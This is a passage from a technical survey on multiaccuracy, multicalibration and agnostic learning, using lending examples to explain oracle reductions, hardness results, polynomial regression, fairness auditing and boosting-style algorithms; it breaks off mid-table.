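*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* gives another example of why repeated calls might help. Each borrower has $n$ independent attributes, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and repays exactly when the last attribute is "yes". The tests are symmetric, meaning they depend only on how many attributes are "yes", not which ones.

A predictor that outputs 1 if the first answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise is perfectly multiaccurate, because swapping the first and last attributes changes neither the population nor any symmetric test. It is also no better than guessing, because the first attribute is unrelated to repayment. The same is true of a predictor based on the second or third attribute. For $n = 25$, an oracle could return 24 useless predictors in a row, although the symmetric rule "at least 13 answers are yes" is right 58 percent of the time.

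Averaging these answers reduces squared error. One such predictor has a squared error of 0.5, and the average of $t$ of them has an error of $1/4 + 1/(4t)$. The best symmetric predictor, which outputs the share of "yes" answers, has an error of $1/4 - 1/(4n)$. With $n = 25$ and $t = 10$, the error is 0.275 for the average and 0.24 for the best symmetric predictor. The average remains multiaccurate, and it is closer to calibrated because the irrelevant attributes partly cancel out.

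But it still has zero correlation with repayment, as does any function of the first 24 attributes. To make progress, we need the oracle to return a function that depends on the last attribute.

If it has returned the first 24 attributes, we can force it to do so by requiring a new predictor that is multiaccurate separately within each group of people who have the same number of "yes" answers to those 24. In the group with 12, a person's total is 13 if the last answer is "yes" and 12 if it is "no". "Exactly 13 answers are yes" is a symmetric test, and everyone in this group who passes it repaid, so the new predictor has to average 1 on them.

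### Learning from repeated calls

In November 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues turned this idea into a general reduction. For every class $C$ and every distribution of records, an algorithm can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in $C$ by making $O(1/\varepsilon^5)$ calls to a multiaccuracy oracle whose error is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, this means 100,000 calls, each with an error of 0.01. The calls are adaptive (each depends on the answers to earlier ones), so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility of learning from a single predictor. The oracle needs to work only for that distribution of records, although the algorithm changes the labels between calls.

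The algorithm needs predictors that are multiaccurate within a level set $S$, but the oracle guarantees multiaccuracy only over the whole population. Relabelling everyone outside $S$ with coin flips would not be enough, because the oracle's predictor could overestimate a group inside $S$ and underestimate it outside, and the errors would cancel.

Instead, the algorithm calls the oracle several times. People in $S$ always keep their real outcomes. Everyone else receives a simulated outcome drawn from the oracle's previous answer. If $p_t$ is the answer to call $t$ and $\delta$ is the oracle's error, then for every test $c$

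$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,c(x)(y - p_t(x))] + \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_{\text{not } S}(x)\,c(x)(p_{t-1}(x) - p_t(x))]\,\bigr| \le \delta.$$

The same error inside $S$ could go undetected at every call only if the predictions outside $S$ kept moving in one direction, which they can't do indefinitely because they must stay between 0 and 1. Averaging the inequality over $k$ calls cancels the terms outside $S$ except for the first and last predictions, which contribute at most $1/k$. The average of the $k$ answers therefore has an error of at most $\delta + 1/k$ on $S$. The algorithm does this for each level set and gives each person the answer for their own level set.

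**Averaging past answers.** The main algorithm proceeds in rounds. Let $r_t$ be the combined predictor from round $t$, and let $a_t(x)$ be the average of $2r_s(x) - 1$ over the earlier rounds $s < t$, with slightly more weight on recent ones. The current guess is

$$g_t(x) = \frac{a_t(x)}{\varepsilon}, \quad \text{clipped to } [-1, 1].$$

So the guess is a firm "yes" or "no" when the past answers clearly lean one way, and something in between when they are nearly balanced. The algorithm then rounds $g_t$ to a grid of width $\varepsilon$ and obtains a new predictor $r_t$ that is multiaccurate within every level set of the rounded $g_t$. Its final output is a weighted average of the guesses from all rounds.

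The online-learning argument takes one individual $x$ and treats the answers $r_1(x), r_2(x), \ldots$ as a sequence of numbers, as if an opponent chose them. The guess $g_t(x)$ is a softened form of "follow the leader", the strategy of always picking whatever would have worked best so far.

The softening is necessary. If the answers are 0.75, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, their plain average is alternately above and below 1/2, and from the second round on a strict majority guess is wrong every time. A guess that changes gradually can't be exploited like this. After about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, it does nearly as well on average as any fixed response to the same sequence. A rule $c$ gives each individual a fixed response, so with both sides averaged over the rounds,

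$$\mathbb{E}[g_t(x)(2r_t(x) - 1)] \ge \mathbb{E}[c(x)(2r_t(x) - 1)] - O(\varepsilon).$$

Replacing $r_t(x)$ with the real outcome $y$ changes the right side little because $r_t$ is multiaccurate for $C$, and the left side little because $r_t$ is right on average within each level set of $g_t$. The guesses therefore have an average correlation with the outcomes within $O(\varepsilon)$ of that of $c$. In the earlier proof that calibrated multiaccuracy gives agnostic learning, calibration of a single predictor justified the replacement on the left.

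There are about $1/\varepsilon$ level sets, so the error on each has to be about $\varepsilon^2$, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ calls per level set. Each of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ calls.

The symmetric-tests example shows that the number of rounds can't be much smaller for any algorithm that computes its queries and output for each individual from that individual's past answers. The oracle can return irrelevant attributes for $n - 1$ rounds, while the best symmetric rule has a correlation proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Setting $n$ to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ makes that correlation larger than $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm must continue past the irrelevant answers, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. It is still unknown whether fewer oracle calls within each round would be enough.

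According to Casacuberta and colleagues, the language model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the proof by suggesting conditioning on level sets and producing early versions of the main algorithm and the hard examples. Its first algorithm needed exponentially many calls, a problem it fixed after further prompting. The researchers then extended the result with convex analysis so that it also covered other losses and swap multicalibration. They also found the connection to online learning, which let them replace an opaque argument with a shorter, simpler one.

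### Hardness results that carry over

An efficient multiaccuracy algorithm would give an efficient agnostic learner, so evidence that agnostic learning is hard, including the cryptographic results for halfspaces, is also evidence that multiaccuracy is hard. NP-hardness results for learners restricted to a particular form of rule do not apply to multiaccuracy in this way, because the reduction outputs an average of many guesses, which may not have that form.

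Statistical-query bounds carry over as well. The algorithm uses real outcomes only inside the oracle calls, and the relabelling doesn't require access to individual examples. Suppose the oracle asks for the average of $\varphi(x, z)$, where $z$ is the real outcome inside $S$ and a simulated one drawn from a known predictor $p$ outside it. That average equals

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varphi(x, 0) + \bigl(\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,y + \mathbf{1}_{\text{not } S}(x)\,p(x)\bigr)\bigl(\varphi(x, 1) - \varphi(x, 0)\bigr)\bigr],$$

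which is the average of a function of the record and the real outcome. One query to the original data answers it with the same tolerance.

The reduction weakens the bounds somewhat. Learning halfspaces on Gaussian data to within $\alpha$ of the best error rate has a lower bound of $d^{\,\Omega(1/\alpha^2)}$. Multiaccuracy with error $\varepsilon$ gives a learner whose excess error is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the implied lower bound for multiaccuracy is $d^{\,\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$. Building the predictor from the known agnostic learner takes about $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the exponents are 100 and 10,000, so a much faster algorithm may be possible, though not a practical one.

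When the search is feasible, multiaccuracy can still require far less computation than multicalibration. With a $(\rho, \tau)$-weak agnostic learner, Casacuberta and colleagues put the number of calls to the learner at about $1/\tau^2$ for multiaccuracy, whether or not the predictor must also be calibrated on the whole population, and about $1/(\rho^2\tau^4)$ for multicalibration. For $\rho = \tau = 0.1$, that is about 100 calls compared with a million.

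## Classes and data distributions for which the search is efficient

A class can be too large to scan and still contain few groups large enough to matter. There are $3^{100}$ conjunctions on 100 yes-or-no attributes. But if the attributes are independent and evenly split, a conjunction of five conditions covers 1/32 of the population, about 3 percent. A lender who wants guarantees for groups of at least 5 percent therefore needs to check only the 64 million conjunctions with at most four conditions.

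Real attributes are correlated, so some longer conjunctions describe large groups too. A program can find them by extending shorter ones, because five conditions can all hold for at least 5 percent of borrowers only if every four of them do. This search is no longer efficient when many attributes record almost the same fact. Twenty such attributes produce about a million conjunctions that all describe nearly the same large group.

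We can also list halfspaces when there are few features. If income is the only feature, we sort the borrowers by income and add up $y - p(x)$ in that order. The running total gives the error on everyone below each cutoff, so one pass checks every cutoff. With two features, a line can divide 1,000 borrowers into members and non-members in 999,002 ways, if no three borrowers lie on one line. With ten features, the corresponding number is about $5 \cdot 10^{23}$.

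### The worst linear test

The search becomes easy for any number of features if we use the weighted score itself as the test, without a cutoff. Let $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers, scaled so that its length $\|x\|$ is at most 1. The tests are $c(x) = \langle w, x \rangle$, the sum of the features weighted by $w$, for every $w$ of length 1. Since the score is linear in $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\langle w, x \rangle (y - p(x))] = \langle w, g \rangle, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}[x\,(y - p(x))].$$

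By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is largest when $w$ points in the direction of $g$, where it equals $\|g\|$, so we can compute one average instead of running infinitely many tests.

Here are 400 borrowers, all with a predicted probability of 0.5. The first feature is income and the second is savings, with 0.5 for high and $-0.5$ for low:

| Income, savings | $x$ | Number | Repaid | Average of $y - p$ |
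|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | (0.5, 0.5) | 100 | 64 | 0.14 |
| High, low | (0.5, −0.5) | 100 | 52 | 0.02 |
| Low, high | (−0.5, 0.5) | 100 | 48 | −0.02 |
| Low, low | (−0.5, −0.5) | 100 | 36 | −0.14 |

Averaging $x(y - p)$ gives $g = (0.04, 0.03)$, which has length 0.05, so the worst test is $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. Testing income alone would show an error of only 0.04, and testing savings alone 0.03. Adding $0.2\langle w, x \rangle$ to the predictions gives 0.64, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.36, which are the repayment rates.

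The amount of data needed doesn't depend on the number of features. Each term $x(y - p(x))$ has length at most 1, so their average over $n$ borrowers typically differs from $g$ by at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 borrowers.

For multicalibration, we compute one such vector for each predicted value $v$:

$$g_v = \mathbb{E}[x\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x) = v\}\,(y - v)].$$

The swap multicalibration error is the sum of the lengths $\|g_v\|$. In the earlier example of two districts with predictions of 0.3 and 0.7, let $x$ be 1 in $S$ and $-1$ in $T$. Then $g_{0.3} = -0.05$ and $g_{0.7} = 0.05$. These cancel in the multiaccuracy error, but their lengths add up to a swap error of 0.1. Ordinary multicalibration requires the same $w$ at every predicted value, so its error is the greatest length of $\sum_v \pm g_v$ over all choices of signs.

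However, a linear test weights errors by feature values instead of counting them equally within a group, so it can miss an error on a halfspace. Suppose 100 borrowers have $x = 0.2$, and 10 more of them repay than predicted. Another 20 have $x = 1$, and two fewer of them repay than predicted. All other predictions are right. The weighted errors cancel, because $0.2 \cdot 10 - 1 \cdot 2 = 0$, but eight more of the 120 borrowers with $x > 0$ repay than predicted. Adding $x^2$ as a second feature detects the error, since $0.04 \cdot 10 - 1 \cdot 2 = -1.6$.

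### Polynomial regression

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2008) generalized this trick in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*. Their method adds every product of up to $k$ features to the record and then fits a linear function of the longer record, which amounts to fitting a polynomial of degree $k$ in the original features. With 100 features, the polynomial has 5,151 terms at degree 2 and 4.6 million at degree 4.

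With labels of $\pm 1$, the method solves a linear program to find the polynomial $q$ that minimizes the average of $|y - q(x)|$. It then picks the cutoff $t$ for which the rule "answer 1 if $q(x) > t$" makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose that for every rule $c$ in $C$, some polynomial $p$ of degree $k$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,|c(x) - p(x)| \le \varepsilon$. Then, apart from sampling error, the method's error rate is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above that of the best rule in $C$.

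To see why, let the best rule $c$ have error rate $\mathrm{opt}$. The distance $|y - c(x)|$ is 2 where $c$ is wrong and 0 elsewhere, so it averages $2\,\mathrm{opt}$. The polynomial close to $c$ therefore has an average distance of at most $2\,\mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$ from the labels, and the fitted polynomial does at least as well. Draw the cutoff uniformly at random between $-1$ and 1. Someone with label 1 and a fitted value of 0.4 gets the wrong answer only if the cutoff is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3, half the distance from 0.4 to 1. The average error rate over all cutoffs is thus at most half the average distance, which is at most $\mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon/2$, and the best cutoff does no worse.

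The condition depends only on the groups and the distribution of records, so it still holds when the correction loop changes the borrowers' labels.

Ordinary least squares is a weaker learner but can still find violations. For independent, evenly split attributes, Kalai and colleagues quote a result of Kearns and colleagues that a least-squares polynomial has an error rate of at most

$$\tfrac12 - \bigl(\tfrac12 - \mathrm{opt}\bigr)^2 + \varepsilon.$$

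If the best rule has correlation $\rho$, the fitted rule has a correlation of about $\rho^2/2$. This is weak agnostic learning, which is enough for the correction loop. However, a correlation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.005, so the loop takes more rounds. Least squares also has a proven error bound of $8\,\mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the best rule's error rate, but this bound is better than random guessing only if the best rule is wrong less than one time in 16.

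Halfspaces satisfy the condition when the attributes are independent and evenly split, or when the records have a log-concave density, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on any bounded convex region. In these cases, the algorithm of Kalai and colleagues runs in time polynomial in the number of features for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

For conjunctions, the method works on every distribution, but more slowly. It takes time $2^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})}$ for $n$ attributes and fixed $\varepsilon$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Whether someone belongs to a conjunction depends only on how many of its conditions hold, so the method needs a polynomial in that count that stays near one value until the last condition holds and then jumps. Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between $-1$ and 1 on an interval and rise steeply just outside it, do this with a degree of about $\sqrt{n}$.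 With 100 attributes, a polynomial of degree 10 has 19 trillion terms, which is too many to fit but far fewer than the $3^{100}$ possible conjunctions.

### How high the degree must be

For halfspaces on Gaussian data, a degree of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, so polynomial regression takes time $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves the matching lower bound, given earlier, for statistical query algorithms, which rely on averages over the data. The bound follows from a more general result that, on Gaussian data, the lowest degree at which polynomials approximate a class roughly determines how long any statistical query algorithm must take to learn it, so none can be much faster than polynomial regression.

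Relaxing the benchmark doesn't help much either. In smoothed agnostic learning, the learner only has to compete with the best halfspace's accuracy after each record is changed slightly at random. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives evidence that the known algorithms, which also use polynomial regression, are essentially optimal for data whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

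For other groups, the degree depends on the size of the group's boundary. The Gaussian surface area of a group is the share of the population within a small distance outside it, divided by that distance. For a halfspace through the centre of the data, it is about 0.4. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) prove in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* that a degree of about $\Gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for groups with surface area at most $\Gamma$. The previous general bound was $\Gamma^2/\varepsilon^4$.

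The proof blurs the group by replacing each person's membership with the average membership of people with similar records. Blurring matters only near the group's boundary, so a group with a small surface area changes little. The blurred group has little fine detail, so a low-degree polynomial can approximate it closely. More blurring allows a lower degree but changes the group more, and the bound comes from balancing the two.

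Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the degrees are:

| Groups | Degree that is enough | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cutoffs on polynomials of degree $k$ | $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Intersections of $k$ halfspaces | $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt{\log k}/\varepsilon$ |
| Convex sets | $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ | none listed |

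This search is efficient only in a loose sense. For a halfspace through the centre, the proof uses a polynomial of degree $8\ln(2/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 2,400 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Fitting a polynomial of that degree to 100 features is impossible in practice. A fit of degree 2 or 3 may well find a strong violation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Auditing decisions on Gaussian data

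A cutoff on a polynomial defines a region with a curved boundary, but a regulator may need to name a group in the class of halfspaces. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first algorithm that returns a halfspace in running time comparable to that of polynomial regression. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) used this algorithm to audit yes-or-no decisions for equal acceptance rates.

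The equivalence in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* doesn't directly give an efficient auditor for a fixed data distribution, because it concerns weak learners that work on every distribution. Classical boosting reweights the examples, and reweighted Gaussian data are no longer Gaussian. Agnostic boosting can avoid this problem by relabelling the examples instead, but many fast learners for a fixed distribution aren't weak agnostic learners. For example, the algorithm in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) handles records distributed uniformly over a sphere. It guarantees an error rate of at most $(1 + \mu)\,\mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the error rate of the best halfspace, and runs in polynomial time for each fixed $\mu > 0$. If the best halfspace is wrong 45 percent of the time and $\mu = 0.2$, the bound is at least 54 percent, which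 is worse than a coin flip. To detect a correlation of $\rho$, the learner needs $\mu < \rho/(1 - \rho)$, so weaker correlations require a smaller $\mu$.

Hsu and colleagues therefore use an additive guarantee and fix the size of the group. Let $g$ be a group that holds exactly half the population. Then

$$\Pr[\text{accepted}] - \Pr[\text{accepted} \mid x \in g] = \tfrac12 - \Pr[\text{the rule "accept members only" matches the decision}].$$

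Suppose $g$ is half the population, and the lender accepts 30 percent of all applicants but 40 percent of $g$. Accepted members then make up 20 percent of the population and rejected non-members 40 percent, so the rule that predicts acceptance for members of $g$ and rejection for everyone else matches 60 percent of decisions. Both sides of the formula equal $-0.1$. As before, the most unequally treated group of this size is the one whose rule, or its opposite, best predicts the decisions, but the overall acceptance rate no longer has to be one half. A similar formula holds for each other fixed group size, and an auditor can try a grid of sizes.

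On standard Gaussian data, the halfspaces that hold half the population are the homogeneous ones, whose boundary passes through the centre. For these, the guarantee is as follows. For any classifier and any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, the auditor takes

$$N = d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon) \cdot \log(1/\delta)$$

examples and runs in time polynomial in $N$ and $d$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it returns a homogeneous halfspace whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by at least the largest such difference among all homogeneous halfspaces, minus $2\varepsilon$. The learner inside it has a multiplicative guarantee, but the auditor sets $\mu = \varepsilon$. Since the best rule or its opposite is wrong at most half the time, the multiplicative part then costs at most $\varepsilon/2$.

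The guarantee covers acceptance rates, not calibration. But the learner works with arbitrary labels, so one could replace the decisions with labels computed from prediction errors.

For halfspaces of all sizes, Hsu and colleagues prove a hardness result by adapting a construction from *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023). In a lending example, the lender picks a secret direction in the space of features, cuts the population into thin stripes perpendicular to it, and accepts the people in every other stripe, with a little noise. Two halfspaces facing in opposite directions can together cover everyone and overlap only inside one accepted stripe. If the lender accepted half the people in each halfspace, matching the overall rate, it would also accept half the people in the overlap. But it accepts nearly everyone there, so the acceptance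 rate in at least one halfspace must differ from the overall rate by an amount proportional to the width of a stripe.

Telling these decisions from coin flips without knowing the direction is a version of learning with errors. If that problem is hard even for algorithms that run in nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time auditor is guaranteed to find even a $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ fraction of the largest unfairness, or can reliably tell whether any unfair halfspace exists.

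The two results cover different ranges of error, so they don't show that homogeneous halfspaces are much easier to search than the rest. The size of the violation the auditor must detect matters more than where the boundary lies. In the hard examples, the unfairness shrinks slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{\log d}$ as the number of features $d$ grows. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the auditor can search all halfspaces in polynomial time with polynomial regression, by labeling each applicant with the decision minus the overall acceptance rate. Homogeneous halfspaces also become hard once the permitted error may shrink, as the hardness result in the section on particular classes shows.

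### Checking the assumption about the data

When an audit assumes Gaussian data, a report of "no violation found" depends on that assumption, which no finite sample can fully verify. Hsu and colleagues point to recent algorithms that check only the properties of the data that the learner needs. If the data pass the check and the audit finds nothing, the auditor can certify that no halfspace in the class has a violation above the permitted error. Real lending data, with yes-or-no attributes and skewed incomes, might well fail the check, and then the auditor could not certify the result.

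A similar check helps when the population changes. Stavropoulos considers groups that low-degree polynomials approximate closely from both above and below, such as halfspaces on Gaussian data. The test multiplies the predictor's outputs by each low-degree product of features and compares the averages on old and new records. If the averages nearly match for every product, no halfspace differs from the predictor much more often on the new population than on the old.

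### Asking for labels at chosen records

Everything so far assumes that borrowers arrive at random. Suppose instead that the auditor could make up a record and learn whether a borrower with that record would repay.

In the earlier example with 100 attributes, the repayment rate is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on whether a borrower has an odd or even number of the eight secret attributes. To test an attribute, the auditor requests the outcomes of two borrowers who differ only in that attribute. If it belongs to the secret set, the two outcomes differ with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Otherwise they differ with probability 0.18. With 50 random pairs for each attribute, a majority vote identifies all eight with a probability above 99 percent. This requires 10,000 outcomes and avoids searching through all subsets of eight attributes.

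When the outcomes follow no simple rule, the algorithm of Goldreich and Levin does the same job. It decides attribute by attribute whether to include it in the subset $U$, which produces a tree of partial choices. Write outcomes as $\pm 1$, and let $A$ be a choice among the first $j$ attributes. The sum of squared correlations over all subsets that extend $A$ is

$$\sum_{U \text{ extends } A} \mathbb{E}[\chi_U(x)\,y]^2 = \mathbb{E}[\chi_A(u)\,\chi_A(u')\,y(u, z)\,y(u', z)],$$

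where $u$ and $u'$ are two random settings of the first $j$ attributes, $z$ is one random setting of the rest, and $y(u,z)$ is the answer for the combined record. Estimating the right side takes pairs of people who agree on all the remaining attributes. Random data almost never contain such pairs, but an auditor with queries can create them. All the squared correlations together sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\rho^2$ branches at each level can contain a subset with correlation $\rho$ or more. The search drops the rest. For $\rho = 0.1$, that leaves at most 100 branches per level, up to estimation error.

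This also makes decision trees searchable when the attributes are independent and evenly split. Each leaf is a conjunction, whose membership test is an average of signed parities. A tree with $s$ leaves is therefore a weighted sum of parities whose absolute weights total at most $s$. If the tree has correlation $\rho$ with the labels, some parity has correlation at least $\rho/s$, and the search finds it. For a tree with 16 leaves and $\rho = 0.1$, the parity's correlation is at least 0.00625, which is enough for a weak agnostic learner.

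When predictions are about people, an auditor can seldom learn the outcome for a made-up record. A lender can look up whether a borrower repaid, but not whether the same person would have repaid with a different job and no savings. Many made-up records also describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

An auditor who can run a lender's model can get its decision on any record, and researchers have long tested lenders and employers by sending them matched fictitious applications. Such queries can help audit acceptance rates, but they help much less with calibration, because the error $y - p(x)$ depends on a real outcome as well as on the prediction.

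### Calibration against a few powers of the prediction

Another way to save work is to ask for less. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, replace the separate check at each predicted value with a few weights. A predictor is degree-$k$ multicalibrated, with permitted error $\alpha$, if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,p(x)^j\,(y - p(x))]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and } j = 0, 1, \ldots, k-1.$$

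Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and higher degrees come closer to full multicalibration.

Degree 2 already rules out overconfidence. With no error, it requires $\mathbb{E}[c\,p^2] = \mathbb{E}[c\,p\,p^*]$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the right side is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[c\,p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[c\,{p^*}^2]}$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,p(x)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[c(x)\,p^*(x)^2].$$

Within each group, the predictions can't be more spread out than the true probabilities. When everyone has an even chance of repaying, a predictor that assigns 0 or 1 by coin flip fails because $\mathbb{E}[p(y-p)] = -0.25$ over the whole population.

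Degree 2 also guarantees a squared error no worse than that of any test in $C$, if we treat the tests as predictors and $C$ contains the constant 1. The difference $p - p^*$ is then orthogonal both to $c$ and to $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - p^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(c - p)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(p - p^*)^2].$$

Some miscalibration remains possible. In this population, each row holds a third of the borrowers:

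| Predicted probability | Share repaid | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The errors sum to zero, and they still do after we multiply each by its prediction. The predictor therefore passes the degree-2 test on the whole population, even though only 30 percent of the people with a prediction of 0.5 repay. The degree-3 test detects the problem, with an error of 0.006.

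A degree-2 search needs four calls to the learner, one for each weight and sign, compared with 20 for a grid of ten intervals. Each call also uses the whole population instead of a single level set, so the signal is stronger. Linear tests need no learner, because the worst test for the weight $p(x)^j$ is the direction of $\mathbb{E}[x\,p(x)^j(y - p(x))]$.

Lowering the degree of multicalibration reduces the number of examples required most when there are more than two outcomes, such as repaid on time, repaid late and defaulted. That number grows exponentially with the number of outcomes for full multicalibration, but only polynomially for a fixed low degree. Every degree includes multiaccuracy, however, so lowering the degree doesn't make the search easy for a class such as halfspaces, where violations of multiaccuracy are already hard to find.

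### Omniprediction for linear scores

A lender who wants good decisions under many losses can sometimes avoid searching for violated groups. Let the competing rules be linear scores $t = \langle w, x \rangle$ with $\|w\| \le 1$, and let the losses have the form

$$\ell(y, t) = G(t) - y\,t,$$

where $G$ is convex with a slope between 0 and 1. Logistic loss is one example, with $G(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. For all these losses $\ell(1,t) - \ell(0,t) = -t$, so the multiaccuracy part of loss outcome indistinguishability involves only linear tests. The calibration part needs accuracy only on each side of every cutoff.

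Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, meet both requirements in one pass over the data. Their algorithm keeps a vector $w$, a set of weights $u_s$ on cutoffs $s$, and two numbers $a$ and $b$ that balance calibration against multiaccuracy. For each new record $x$ it computes

$$h(v) = a\sum_s u_s\,\mathrm{sign}(v - s) - b\,\langle w, x \rangle$$

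at every $v$ on a grid of width $\varepsilon$. It looks for a prediction $v$ that keeps $h(v)(v - y)$ small whichever outcome follows. If $h(0) \ge 0$, it predicts 0, and if $h(1) \le 0$, it predicts 1. Otherwise $h$ changes sign between two neighbouring grid values, and the algorithm picks one of them at random so that $h$ averages zero. After seeing the outcome, it shifts weight towards the cutoffs and the direction with the largest errors so far. The final predictor uses the rule from a randomly chosen round.

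This takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and about $d + 1/\varepsilon$ steps per example. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 examples and two million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more general method from 2025 needed the same number of examples, but its original version called an oracle for the best halfspace, which is NP-hard to find. Hu and colleagues need no such oracle, and a later version of the 2025 method, developed independently, also removes it.

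The result is consistent with the hardness of learning halfspaces. The predictor is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best logistic regression, and as the best linear score under every other loss in the family. The guarantee doesn't cover the best rule of the form "approve if $\langle w, x \rangle \ge 0$" when the lender's loss is the number of wrong decisions, because a rule with a cutoff is not a linear score.

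An earlier algorithm by Hu, Tian and Yang, also from 2025, returned a mixture of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ components, each applying an increasing function to one linear score. They asked whether a single component would be enough, and Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved that it is in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*. Some predictor of the form $p(x) = f(\langle w, x \rangle)$, with $f$ nondecreasing, matches every linear competitor exactly under all the losses at once. This holds even if repayment depends on the features in a far more complicated way, because the competitors are also linear.

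A lender could publish such a predictor as one weight per feature and one curve. Bateni and colleagues show that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn an approximate version when the losses are smooth enough. But their learner works by a finite search, and they don't claim it runs in polynomial time.

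## Searching with standard learning software, and results on real data

A lender with too many groups to check one by one can search them using software it already has, such as a linear regression or a program that fits decision trees. The program fits a function $h(x)$ that predicts the error $y - p(x)$ from each borrower's record. If $h$ also correlates with the errors on borrowers not used in the fit, the lender adds a multiple of $h$ to the predictions, computes the new errors and runs the program again.

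This is the correction loop with regression as the learner. Adding a suitable multiple of any function that correlates with the errors lowers the squared error. So if no multiple of any function in the program's class can lower it, none of those functions correlates with the errors, and $p$ is multiaccurate for that class. For multicalibration, the program also has to take the current predictions into account.

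### A separate regression for each predicted value

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, do this by splitting the data into level sets. Their algorithm, LSBoost, runs an ordinary regression of the outcomes on the records within each level set. It replaces the level set's single value with the fitted values, rounded to a grid, and repeats this with the new level sets until a round hardly lowers the squared error.

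In the earlier example, 200 borrowers all received a prediction of 0.6, but 45 percent of the self-employed and 70 percent of the others repaid. A regression with self-employment as a feature predicts 0.45 for the self-employed and 0.70 for the others, which reduces the squared error in the level set from 0.24 to 0.225. This works without relabeling the data or naming the group, but the data must include self-employment as a feature.

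The proof assumes that the program finds the exact least-squares fit in a class $H$ on whatever subset of the data it receives, and that $H$ still contains each function after we rescale it or add a constant. Linear regression satisfies both conditions for linear functions. LSBoost then stops within $2B/\alpha$ rounds with

$$\sum_v \Pr[p(x) = v]\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[h(x)(y - v) \mid p(x) = v]\bigr)^2 \le \alpha$$

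for every $h$ in $H$ with $h(x)^2 \le B$. Because this measure squares the errors, the sum form used earlier is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. To get the sum form down to 0.01 with $B = 1$, we need $\alpha = 0.0001$, which means up to 20,000 rounds on a grid of about 20,000 values. With 100,000 borrowers, that leaves an average of five for each regression, so the theorem says little about a run on a sample of this size.

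Globus-Harris and colleagues also show that multicalibration for $H$ forces the predictions to equal $p^*$ if and only if $H$ satisfies a weak learning condition. The condition requires that, on every subset of the population where the true probabilities vary, some function in $H$ predicts better than the best constant. Linear functions fail this condition in the parity example, where $p^*$ is 0.9 or 0.1 but no linear function predicts better than the constant 1/2. Nobody can check the condition directly, because it involves $p^*$.

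### The prediction as an extra feature

We can add the current prediction to each borrower's record as another feature instead of splitting the data. The program then fits the outcomes on the whole population, its output becomes the next prediction, and the process repeats. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) uses this procedure and rounds the predictions only once, at the end.

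What it guarantees depends on which changes the program can make to a prediction $u$. Suppose the program finds the best available change in each round, and the process stops when a round lowers the squared error by less than $\alpha$. For tests $b(x)$ whose average square is at most 1, the results are:

| Changes the program can make | Guarantee | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Add any multiple of $b(x)$ to $u$ | Multiaccuracy | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
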